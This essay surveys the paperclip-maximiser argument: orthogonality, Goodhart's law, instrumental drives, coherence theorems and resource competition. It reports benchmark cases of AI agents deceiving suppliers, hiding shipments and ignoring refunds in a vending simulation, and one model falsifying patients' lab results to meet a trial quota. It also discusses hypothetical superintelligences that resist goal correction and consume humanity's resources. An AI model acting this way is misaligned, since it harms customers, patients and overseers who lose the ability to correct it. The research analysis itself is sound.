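# The paperclip maximiser and human inefficiency: would a superintelligence convert everything it can reach?

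## The paperclip argument and the ways human inefficiency is used in it

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligent machine whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to argue that a machine could destroy humanity without malice or faulty reasoning, because people live on matter and energy that could be used to make paperclips. By some measures, people use a lot of resources for the amount of thinking they do. Defenders and critics of the argument both cite this inefficiency but draw incompatible conclusions from it.

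### The thought experiment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the example its usual form in 2003. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, since it was good at only one thing. A superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In Bostrom's scenario, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

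Such an agent would resist changes to its top goal because it judges every option by how far that option advances the goal. Suppose its top goal is X and it considers rewriting itself to want Y instead. A future self that wants Y will probably bring about less X, so the agent would reject the rewrite. Bostrom restricted this reasoning to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal. People have competing drives that shift with their state, and may have no top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them.

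Later versions changed the details. In one that the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, attributes to Bostrom, the machine sits in a paperclip factory and has the top-level goal of maximising production, which makes the fatal mistake look like an ordinary business instruction. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, defines the goal exactly. The agent's utility is linear in the total time that paperclips last, added up across all paperclips over the lifetime of the universe. If the first paperclip lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂ and so on, the agent ranks outcomes by the sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long, so the goal is open-ended, meaning that the agent can always use more resources to serve it a little better.

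Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubted that an agent would be safer with a bounded goal, one that a limited amount of resources can fully meet. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as no alternative has higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, repeats the example with ten paperclips and classes it as "infrastructure profusion", the diversion of most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. The example assumes that extra checks have no downside that matters to the agent, which may stop if it has even a slight reason to.

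### The Riemann hypothesis case

In a predecessor of the paperclip argument, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur) might take over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needed. The attribution is a little uncertain, as *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described a version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible) and exterminates humanity in the process.

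Yudkowsky saw two ways for this to happen. A machine that cares about people might fail to notice what its plan would do to them, but he thought that unlikely in a machine clever enough to convert a solar system. Or its builders might make the proof its only top-level goal. A person who asks for a proof wants it for some further purpose, needs somebody to be around to read it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. A builder who copies only the goal into the machine leaves out these reasons and limits. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" on the builder's part.

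Parts of the idea are older still. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces one of them to Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, in which machines that exist to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every aspect of life and lobotomise those who resist. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a society of machines that carries on in complex and interesting ways after humans go extinct, but apparently to no purpose, because no one is left to be interested.

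On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. So the problem did not need a solar system's worth of computing. The argument still holds, because it concerned a machine whose only goal was the proof, whereas Claude was working with a mathematician who had asked for one. Yudkowsky took a gloomier view, calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

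### A bad instruction or an accident of training

Writers on AI safety distinguish outer alignment failure, in which people give the machine the wrong goal, from inner alignment failure, in which they give it one goal and training produces another. Most readers took the paperclip story as an example of outer alignment failure, but Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant inner alignment failure. In his version, the machine's internal processes settle on a goal that looks random to people, and the thing that best satisfies it happens to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. This is why the wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, is titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. The revision history of the same entry on the Alignment Forum shows that editors also changed the credit for the story, from Bostrom's 2003 paper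 to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to a post by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list.

That post dates from March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference, though he may have written the paper earlier. It mentions in passing an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, but does not explain how the intelligence got that goal. Bostrom attributes the goal to a design mistake, so readers who found a lesson about bad specification in his paper read it correctly, whatever Yudkowsky had in mind. The second form of Yudkowsky's 2001 Riemann case also depends on builders installing the wrong goal.

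The dispute over how the machine got its goal changes little about the question of resources, because a machine with the goal of making paperclips has the same use for iron and electricity either way. The dispute matters a good deal for prevention, because wording the goal more carefully could help against a bad instruction but would do much less against a goal that nobody wrote down.

### Why intelligence would not correct the goal

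An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. This distinction begins the reply to a common first reaction to the paperclip maximiser, that no being so clever would care about anything so silly. For the maximiser, steel and power stations are instrumental goals. So is its own intelligence, which it would improve only because a cleverer machine makes more paperclips. The maximiser uses its final goal as the standard for criticising its instrumental ones, so it would consider a steelworks that yields no extra paperclips a mistake.

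Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalises this to say that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He finds some support in David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If that is right, a machine could learn every fact about human suffering and still have no motive to prevent it. But the thesis does not depend on Hume's view, because even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

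Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. This man is arguably irrational, but he could still be extremely good at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays. The paperclip argument requires only that kind of competence from the machine.

The thesis has limits, most of which Bostrom acknowledges. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals real methods of building AI would produce, or how often. Bostrom adds that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate engineering claim that needs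 its own evidence.

### Efficiency and waste

Bostrom describes better technology, at its simplest, as "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". What counts as better therefore depends on which outputs are valued. Efficiency is the amount of a stated output obtained per unit of a stated input, so calling something efficient has no definite meaning until both are named. Waste also depends on whose goal is in question, because it means using a resource in a way that achieves less of a stated goal than another available use would.

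Suppose a valley with farms, a river and a town of 10,000 people could produce a billion paperclips a year if factories covered all of it. By human standards, building the factories would be an enormous waste, because the valley would no longer support anyone and nobody needs the paperclips. The machine would see the valley as wasted already, since its sunlight grows wheat that feeds people without adding any paperclips. Leaving the valley alone would mean forgoing a billion paperclips a year, so by the machine's standard it is more efficient to build the factories. Humans and the machine can agree on every physical fact about the valley and still disagree about which use is wasteful, because they are counting different outputs.

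Bostrom mentions a milder case from human economic history, that of the Luddites, English handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made textile production more efficient, but the weavers expected to lose the value of their skills and so may still have had good reason to oppose them. Bostrom therefore insists that anyone weighing a technology's costs and benefits must do so by the final values of some specified agent.

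### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent's goal is open-ended and leaves people out.
2. A capable agent uses resources efficiently and gains from having more of them.
3. It can get far more from energy and matter than people do.
4. People are therefore not the best use of the energy and matter they consume.
5. Nothing outweighs the gain from taking it.

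If all five hold, the agent takes the resources people need to survive, and they die whether or not it intended to kill them.

The goal in the first premise could be something less eccentric than paperclips, such as a proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it tends to stop tracking what they want once someone pushes hard to maximise it (Goodhart's law). The LessWrong entry gives the example of a machine that counts smiles as a measure of happiness and ends up covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The gain from extra resources in the second premise is an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means.

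The third premise's comparison with people is ambiguous about which output is being measured. If the output is paperclips, people produce almost none and the comparison is hardly worth making. If it is useful thinking, which the agent could spend on designing better factories, the comparison depends on how much energy people and machines each use per thought. Much of the disagreement about human inefficiency comes from switching between these two readings. In the fourth premise, "best use" means best for the agent's goal and implies nothing about what people are worth.

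The last premise is short but important, because an agent can know of a better use for something and still not find it worth taking. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that the benefit from converting the entire solar system might be "extremely minor" and conversion would still be desirable to an agent whose goals give no weight to how things currently stand. In Bostrom's example, a machine that calculates pi turns on people when it expects more decimals from destroying them than from continuing to cooperate, so anything that raises the number it expects from cooperation, or lowers the number it expects from destruction, is a reason not to. He also notes that people might be a threat to the machine as well as a source of raw material, which would give it a reason to remove them even if they used no resources worth having.

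Human inefficiency enters the debate at several of these points, and in more than one direction:

- People are the most intelligent beings known and they waste a great deal, so intelligence does not bring efficiency.
- An efficient thinker needs little, so a superintelligence would have no reason to take much.
- Thought costs so much energy that a superintelligence could never exist.
- People do their thinking at such expense that a superintelligence would replace them, or else they do it so cheaply that it would keep them on.
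- People consume so little, beside everything else within a superintelligence's reach, that removing them would not be worth the effort.

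## How a goal that leaves people out draws resources away from them

Many goals leave people out without harming them. A chess program's goal, for example, omits people's health but doesn't damage it. The first premise of the paperclip argument is that the agent's goal is open-ended and leaves people out, so the argument needs to explain how leaving people out comes to harm them. Goodhart's law is part of the explanation. The rest concerns resources, because an agent that wants more of one thing has to take the energy and matter from somewhere.

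### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers use it "for control purposes". People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, which seemed a close enough measure of winning. The program scored more by hitting the same three targets repeatedly than by finishing the race.

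Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that produce such failures. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest scores also favours large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be good, but not as good as their height suggests. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects, reasonably, that this doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The regressional variant can still do damage if the errors are extreme enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors give only a very weak form of the law. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with a lower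 true value among the top scorers.

In the extremal variant, a relationship holds over the familiar range but breaks down outside it, as the relationship between wind speed and height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. In the causal variant, someone's intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. The adversarial variant needs another agent with its own aims. The usual example is the (possibly invented) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

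The paperclip story relies mostly on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A factory's output tracks its owner's interests at any volume an ordinary factory can reach, but that is no evidence that it still would in a world where all the iron is paperclips. The story doesn't need random error, which would only make the factory a little disappointing, and it doesn't need the machine to cheat anyone's measure. *Embedded Agency* adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, so the goal may look fine in every test on a weaker machine. In Yudkowsky's version, the goal is an accident of training, and nobody chose paperclips as a proxy for anything. Goodhart's law may help explain how the training went wrong, but the harm that follows requires only a goal that leaves people out and resources that people also need.

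The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a general form of the extremal argument. A slightly wrong goal can agree with the right one over a small range of options, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger range, where the two may stop agreeing. If they do, the option that scores highest on the wrong goal is no better, judged by the right goal, than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless to people. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

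### A shared budget

Competition for resources is one reason a superintelligence might convert everything it can reach. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagined a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal mentions only some of them. More of any attribute raises the person's utility but also uses more of a shared budget, and each attribute has a minimum level. The robot keeps increasing its own score until it reaches the maximum possible.

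If this process settles, every attribute missing from the robot's goal ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed budget on something its goal includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not yet have settled.

That alone need not be bad for the person, since the floor might be comfortable. But by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, a low enough floor for a missing attribute leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, whichever incomplete goal the robot has. This holds exactly when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually make this so, because each further unit of one good is worth less while the sacrifices needed to get it still matter.

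In a simple example, a society has 100 units of energy to divide between machine computation, *c*, and human life, *h*. The true value of a division is √*c* + √*h*, so both uses matter and both have diminishing returns. The machine's goal depends only on *c*. The table also shows the number of thoughts produced, assuming that machines produce ten per unit of energy and people produce one.

| Energy for people (*h*) | Energy for machines (*c*) | Thoughts (10*c* + *h*) | True value (√*c* + √*h*) |
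|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 280 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 550 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 820 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 99 | 991 | 10.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

At the start, an extra unit of energy is worth about twice as much to the machines as to people, so moving energy to the machines raises the society's total value. That total peaks at an even split. It is back to its starting level when people have 20 units left, and taking their last unit removes 1.0 of value while adding only 0.05. The machine's own score rises with every transfer, so its goal gives it no reason to stop at the even split.

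The result depends on several assumptions and weakens or disappears without them. If true value were *c* + *h*, it would stay at 100 however the energy was split, so removing people would not lower it. If the machine could not reduce people's share below 40 units, true value would finish at 14.1, higher than at the start. Machines that ran on energy people could never use would not compete with them. A machine too weak to go beyond an even split would only raise true value, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting an optimiser's power for similar reasons.

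People could also change the goal while the machine is running. In the example, they would count only *c* until the split was even and then switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such steering can work if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't hinder the corrections. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes into the counted ones. A wasteful machine might destroy much of what people care about for a trivial gain, and in that case the only safe course is to turn it off immediately. This would help little against the paperclip maximiser, which would resist having its goal changed.

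A goal can go wrong in this way even when it mentions the right end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper, describes an agent that can reach a valuable end only through a means that is slightly undesirable in itself. The mistaken goal gives the agent some credit for the means, in one version a twentieth of the credit for the end. Reaching the end returns the agent to a state where it gets no credit for a very long time, but it gets credit at every step it stays at the means, so it stays there permanently. By the same reasoning, a machine given a little credit for stockpiling steel might never build the hospital the steel was for.

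These results are about models that the Earth may not resemble. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that the work on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, does not directly address which models would be informative about extinction. The theorem helps explain the danger in the first premise and shows what would have to be true for it to arise, but not how likely that is.

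### Thought per joule is also a proxy

Thought per joule (a joule is a unit of energy), the measure by which people look inefficient, leaves out everything else energy does for them. Between the first and last rows of the table, the number of thoughts more than triples while true value falls by a quarter, so someone who counted only thoughts would see the change as progress.

The example is somewhat biased, though, because it measures value by energy spent rather than thoughts produced. Suppose instead that the machines' value comes from their thoughts, so that true value is √(10*c*) + √*h*. The original split is then worth 23.1, a world with no people is worth 31.6, and the best split, which leaves people about 9 units, is worth 33.2. Efficiency now matters a good deal, since most of the energy ought to move to the machines, and even removing everyone is better than keeping the original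 split, though it is still not the best option.

Using logarithms instead of square roots would change the conclusion again. Value would then fall without limit as people's share approached zero, and no amount of machine thought would make up for losing them. We cannot determine which curve is right by measuring energy, because the choice is a judgement about what matters. Humans are inefficient, so replacing them would yield more thought, but counting that as a gain requires a further moral premise.

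### Worthy successors

Some people accept such a premise. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that title, a phrase that conveys much of the view's appeal. Parents hope their children will surpass them and do not expect them to be copies. If thinking and experience make a life valuable, it should not matter whether they happen in flesh or silicon, and a mind that gets more of them from the same sunlight uses it better. On this view, insisting that the future belong to humans is mere favouritism towards one's own kind.

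In a related criticism that Carlsmith discusses at length, the economist Robin Hanson accuses writers on AI risk of treating machines as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Hanson argues that human descendants, left to themselves, would also come to have values quite unlike ours. He asks why, if we can tolerate this in our descendants, we can't tolerate it in machines.

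Carlsmith finds parts of this unconvincing but thinks it exposes a real problem with the extremal argument, which sets no threshold for how far values must differ before the difference is fatal. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians chiefly want to prevent suffering. The two groups are similar people who think in similar ways, but if each optimised the universe to the limit, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it. By that standard, most people are paperclip maximisers to one another. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and thinks a great many humans would produce something much better than paperclips.

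Believers in worthy successors reject the example's diminishing returns between people and machines. They might say that true value is 2*c* + *h*, which rises from 120 to 200 as people disappear. That position is coherent, but it does little to justify the paperclip maximiser, whose thoughts would all be about wire and factories. Thought per joule measures how much thinking is done, not whether the thoughts are worth having or whether anyone enjoys them. Somebody who agreed that the larger total was better could also still object to killing people to reach it, and a sum over units of energy doesn't account for that objection.

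### Goals with a limit

Carlsmith asks in passing whether an AI's wants could be made satisfiable, if human wants can be satisfied. An agent told to make a million paperclips needs a few tonnes of wire and should then be finished, leaving nearly all the available resources untouched. Bostrom argues that it would instead keep checking its count, a claim that is easier to assess with arithmetic.

Suppose that after making the last paperclip, the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has miscounted, and that each recount halves the remaining doubt. The tenth recount then raises its chance of success by about one in a billion. Unused energy is worth nothing to this agent, so it recounts, and it would build better counting machines if those helped. If each recount carried a penalty of one billionth of the value of success, the agent would stop after nine. The argument that a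 limited target still leads to unlimited resource use is therefore sound for an agent that cares only about the probability of reaching its target, but quite fragile for any other. The penalty also has to cover the right things. A penalty for using electricity would not protect anybody's water supply, and the choice of what to penalise is one more incomplete specification.

Another kind of limit comes from biology, where a body needs its temperature to stay within a range and too much heat is as bad as too little. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, recommend goals of this kind, in which overshooting harms what the agent is pursuing, and cite an argument that such goals reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour. Such a goal removes the motive to pile up more of the target quantity, but the agent can still be unsure whether the quantity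 is in range, so Bostrom's point about checking still applies.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested whether today's AI agents treat limited goals as limited. These agents are language models, the systems behind chatbots, that act by issuing commands or choosing among options. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple text tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. At every step the models saw their rewards, which penalised excess. Both models could usually hold a single quantity near a target, but they often let one grow unchecked when they had two to hold steady.

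In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units over its target for the second quantity by step 28. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions the additions kept growing until they reached 325 at a time. It finished 10,978 units over the target. In a task with two harvests that each brought diminishing rewards, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its effort between them, then put everything into one from step 11, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to keep a balance helped, though not every time.

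Pihlakas and Kuriakose think that language models may be biased towards unlimited maximising even when they seem moderate. They also suggest that the models copy their own recent actions. I find that explanation easier to believe for the trial above, because "15, 20, 25" looks like a model continuing a number pattern.

 The paper prints examples of failure rather than failure rates, and some trials ran to the end without trouble.

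Newer models show more balance. *EcoGym* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in three simulated economies. In the freelance-work economy, a leading agent settled into a routine of inspecting tasks, submitting solutions and restoring its energy. No model led in all three economies.

Groups of AI agents that share a resource sometimes exhaust it and sometimes underuse it. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models harvested apples that regrow, and used up the supply in fewer than 250 steps. Human groups coped with almost every disruption over 1,000 steps, even though their apples regrew more slowly. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve and no way to communicate, and told each only to keep itself running. It treats overuse as a failure of coordination, which means that agents can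 exhaust a common supply even if none of them has a goal that requires unlimited energy. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which groups of nine agents took too little.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a closer match to a goal that leaves people out. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models, each of which started with $500 and ran six times. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The earlier Claude Opus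 5 ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The models were told to make as much money as possible, so the test is little evidence of what they would want unprompted, but it does show them shifting costs onto suppliers and customers, whose losses the score doesn't count.

Training on a narrow score may also change behaviour elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its own payoff in a repeated game against a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray the partner, and afterwards it behaved more selfishly in unrelated tests, such as one about dividing money with a stranger.

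Even a limited target can lead an AI agent to cause harm. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios where honest work would miss a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of all 25 patients who had narrowly failed, although changing 20 would have met the quota. Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only made it attractive. Across both, a panel of AI judges found deliberate violations in 62.8% of runs by Grok 4.20, 43.8% by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.2% by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in its 80 runs. Li and colleagues caution that these rates do not estimate how often violations happen in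 real use.

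## Why a capable agent is expected to be efficient, and whether efficiency means using less

The second premise of the paperclip argument is that a capable agent uses resources efficiently and gains from having more of them. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a household that insulates its house well has less use for a bigger boiler. One objection to the paperclip argument is that a superintelligence's efficiency would similarly leave it with less use for extra resources.

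### Omohundro's drives

The best-known argument for both claims comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) describes rational agents as devices for turning resources into expected utility. It argues from physics that anything an agent might do takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and that having more of these lets the agent achieve almost any goal better.

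In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that such agents would have four "drives", which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The efficiency drive pushes an agent to get more out of the resources it already has, and the acquisition drive pushes it to get more resources. The other two are self-preservation and creativity, which is the search for new ways to increase utility. Drives need not be urges like hunger. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with people on planes, who have generally bought tickets, though nobody concludes that they enjoy buying them.

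The case for efficiency rests mostly on comparing the resources an improvement uses with those it saves. Omohundro (2013) pointed out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that an improvement uses resources once and then brings benefits for as long as the agent runs. Suppose a paperclip factory uses 100 units of energy a day, and a redesign that takes 1,000 units would save one unit a day. The redesign recovers the energy it used after 1,000 days. A machine that expects to run for a billion years should therefore start immediately, but an owner who plans to close the factory in two years shouldn't bother. For the same reason, the machine should stop looking for savings once the search uses more than it is likely to save, so even a very capable agent would leave some inefficiency in place.

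Omohundro also described how an efficient agent would divide its resources. If a body would benefit more from a slightly larger heart than from slightly larger lungs, it would do better with a bigger heart and smaller lungs. In the best design, a little extra space has the same marginal value (the benefit from one more unit) wherever it goes. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle and applied it to computer memory, software and the division of resources within a group.

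The efficiency principle threatens people even without a drive to acquire resources. A paperclip maximiser that controlled the farming valley from the earlier example would keep moving land from wheat to factories, because wheat that feeds people who make no paperclips has no marginal value to it. Whether the loss of the farms counts as efficiency or acquisition depends only on who controlled the valley beforehand.

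The acquisition drive is the source of what Omohundro called "most of the scary scenarios". In the 2013 example, a robot whose only goal is to win chess games could use more computers, chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines and rob banks. Omohundro suggested that a weaker party could defend itself with "energy encryption", scrambling its energy so that nobody else can use it. A stronger party would then gain more from trading than from conquest, but people have no comparable way to protect their farmland.

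The fact that resources would help an agent does not quite show that it would pursue them. Arbital points out that a $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but a sensible traveller would not choose it if they could buy one for $400. The claim that an agent would acquire resources therefore requires that no plan without acquisition does better. Arbital describes this as plausible for a strategy as general as "acquire resources", but much less so for a specific one such as mining them with pickaxes.

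### The coherence argument

Omohundro's reasoning assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent scores each possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. The coherence argument is meant to show that an agent that never wastes resources by its own standards will act this way, however it works internally.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Served mushroom, the diner pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onion and back to mushroom, ending with the original slice and one penny less. The diner's strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy does better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Omohundro called such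 faults vulnerabilities and gave the example of a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in a car bumper.

Yudkowsky then considers a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he has spent money that could have saved 29 more people. To avoid such losses, he must act as though he had set a single price on a life, buying everything that saves lives for less than that price and rejecting everything that costs more. He need not have a price in mind or value money at all. This is an example of Omohundro's balance principle, because when a budget is well spent, moving a dollar from one use to another would save no more lives.

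Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning about bets to argue that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must weigh uncertain outcomes by something that behaves like probability. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing to achieve. A superintelligence might still have faults, but people would be unlikely to spot them, so it would look coherent from the outside.

### What the theorems leave open

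Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that a powerful agent would look coherent but denied that much follows from this. His *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives a simple construction under which any behaviour counts as perfect maximisation. After any given history, the action the agent would take scores 1 point and every other action scores 0, so the agent gets the highest possible score at every step. A robot that twitches according to a list of random numbers passes this test as easily as a paperclip maximiser does, yet it has no reason to take anyone's resources.

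This weakens the pizza example too. If the diner enjoys swapping slices, they spent the penny on entertainment and wasted nothing. Since waste depends on the agent's goal, we can't infer from its avoidance of waste alone that it wants something that takes a lot of matter. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

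Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. The utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it is as long as the behaviour it describes and useless for predicting the next movement, whereas one that counts paperclips is short and predicts a great deal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked, that coherence arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour without necessarily proving that agents will show it.

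The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the theorems themselves in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, often cited in this debate, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms. It does not involve waste or dominated strategies. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes two of the axioms. One is completeness, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them.

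Thornley doubts that a capable agent has to satisfy completeness. Someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but it may well not. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It seems to leave the person open to exploitation, because they might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

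They can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. They gave up the egg with the dollar, so they refuse the egg without it and keep the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every trap of this kind without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore avoid pointless losses without being an expected utility maximiser.

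A commenter replied with a short proof that an agent nobody can drain of money cannot have circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it falls well short of showing that such an agent maximises expected utility. They also agreed that the theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because that also requires an argument that the AI will pursue goals.

These objections make no difference to the maximiser itself. It cares about paperclips by definition, and it has no preferential gaps because it can compare any two outcomes by adding up how long their paperclips last. The objections do count against the more general claim that any sufficiently capable agent will come to resemble it. An agent could have a preferential gap between a valley full of factories and a valley full of people. It could then leave the valley alone without being foolish by its own standards,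 though the gap wouldn't stop it from building the factories either. Shah argued only that intelligence does not guarantee goals, and left open whether people will build goal-directed machines anyway. People have an obvious reason to build them, since most customers want results.

### Whether a narrow goal makes an agent less efficient

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds that a silly goal does not handicap the agent that has it. On this view, designing a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would add only one difficulty to those of designing any superintelligence, which is working out how to make a lot of paperclips. If narrow goals instead made agents inefficient, the first two premises of the paperclip argument would be in tension.

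*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that a paperclip maximiser could exist but would be unlikely to survive in competition with other advanced minds. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so as the machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out which arrangements of matter still count as paperclips. It must also keep treating the goal as final after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake would not need this extra computation, so over time they should win.

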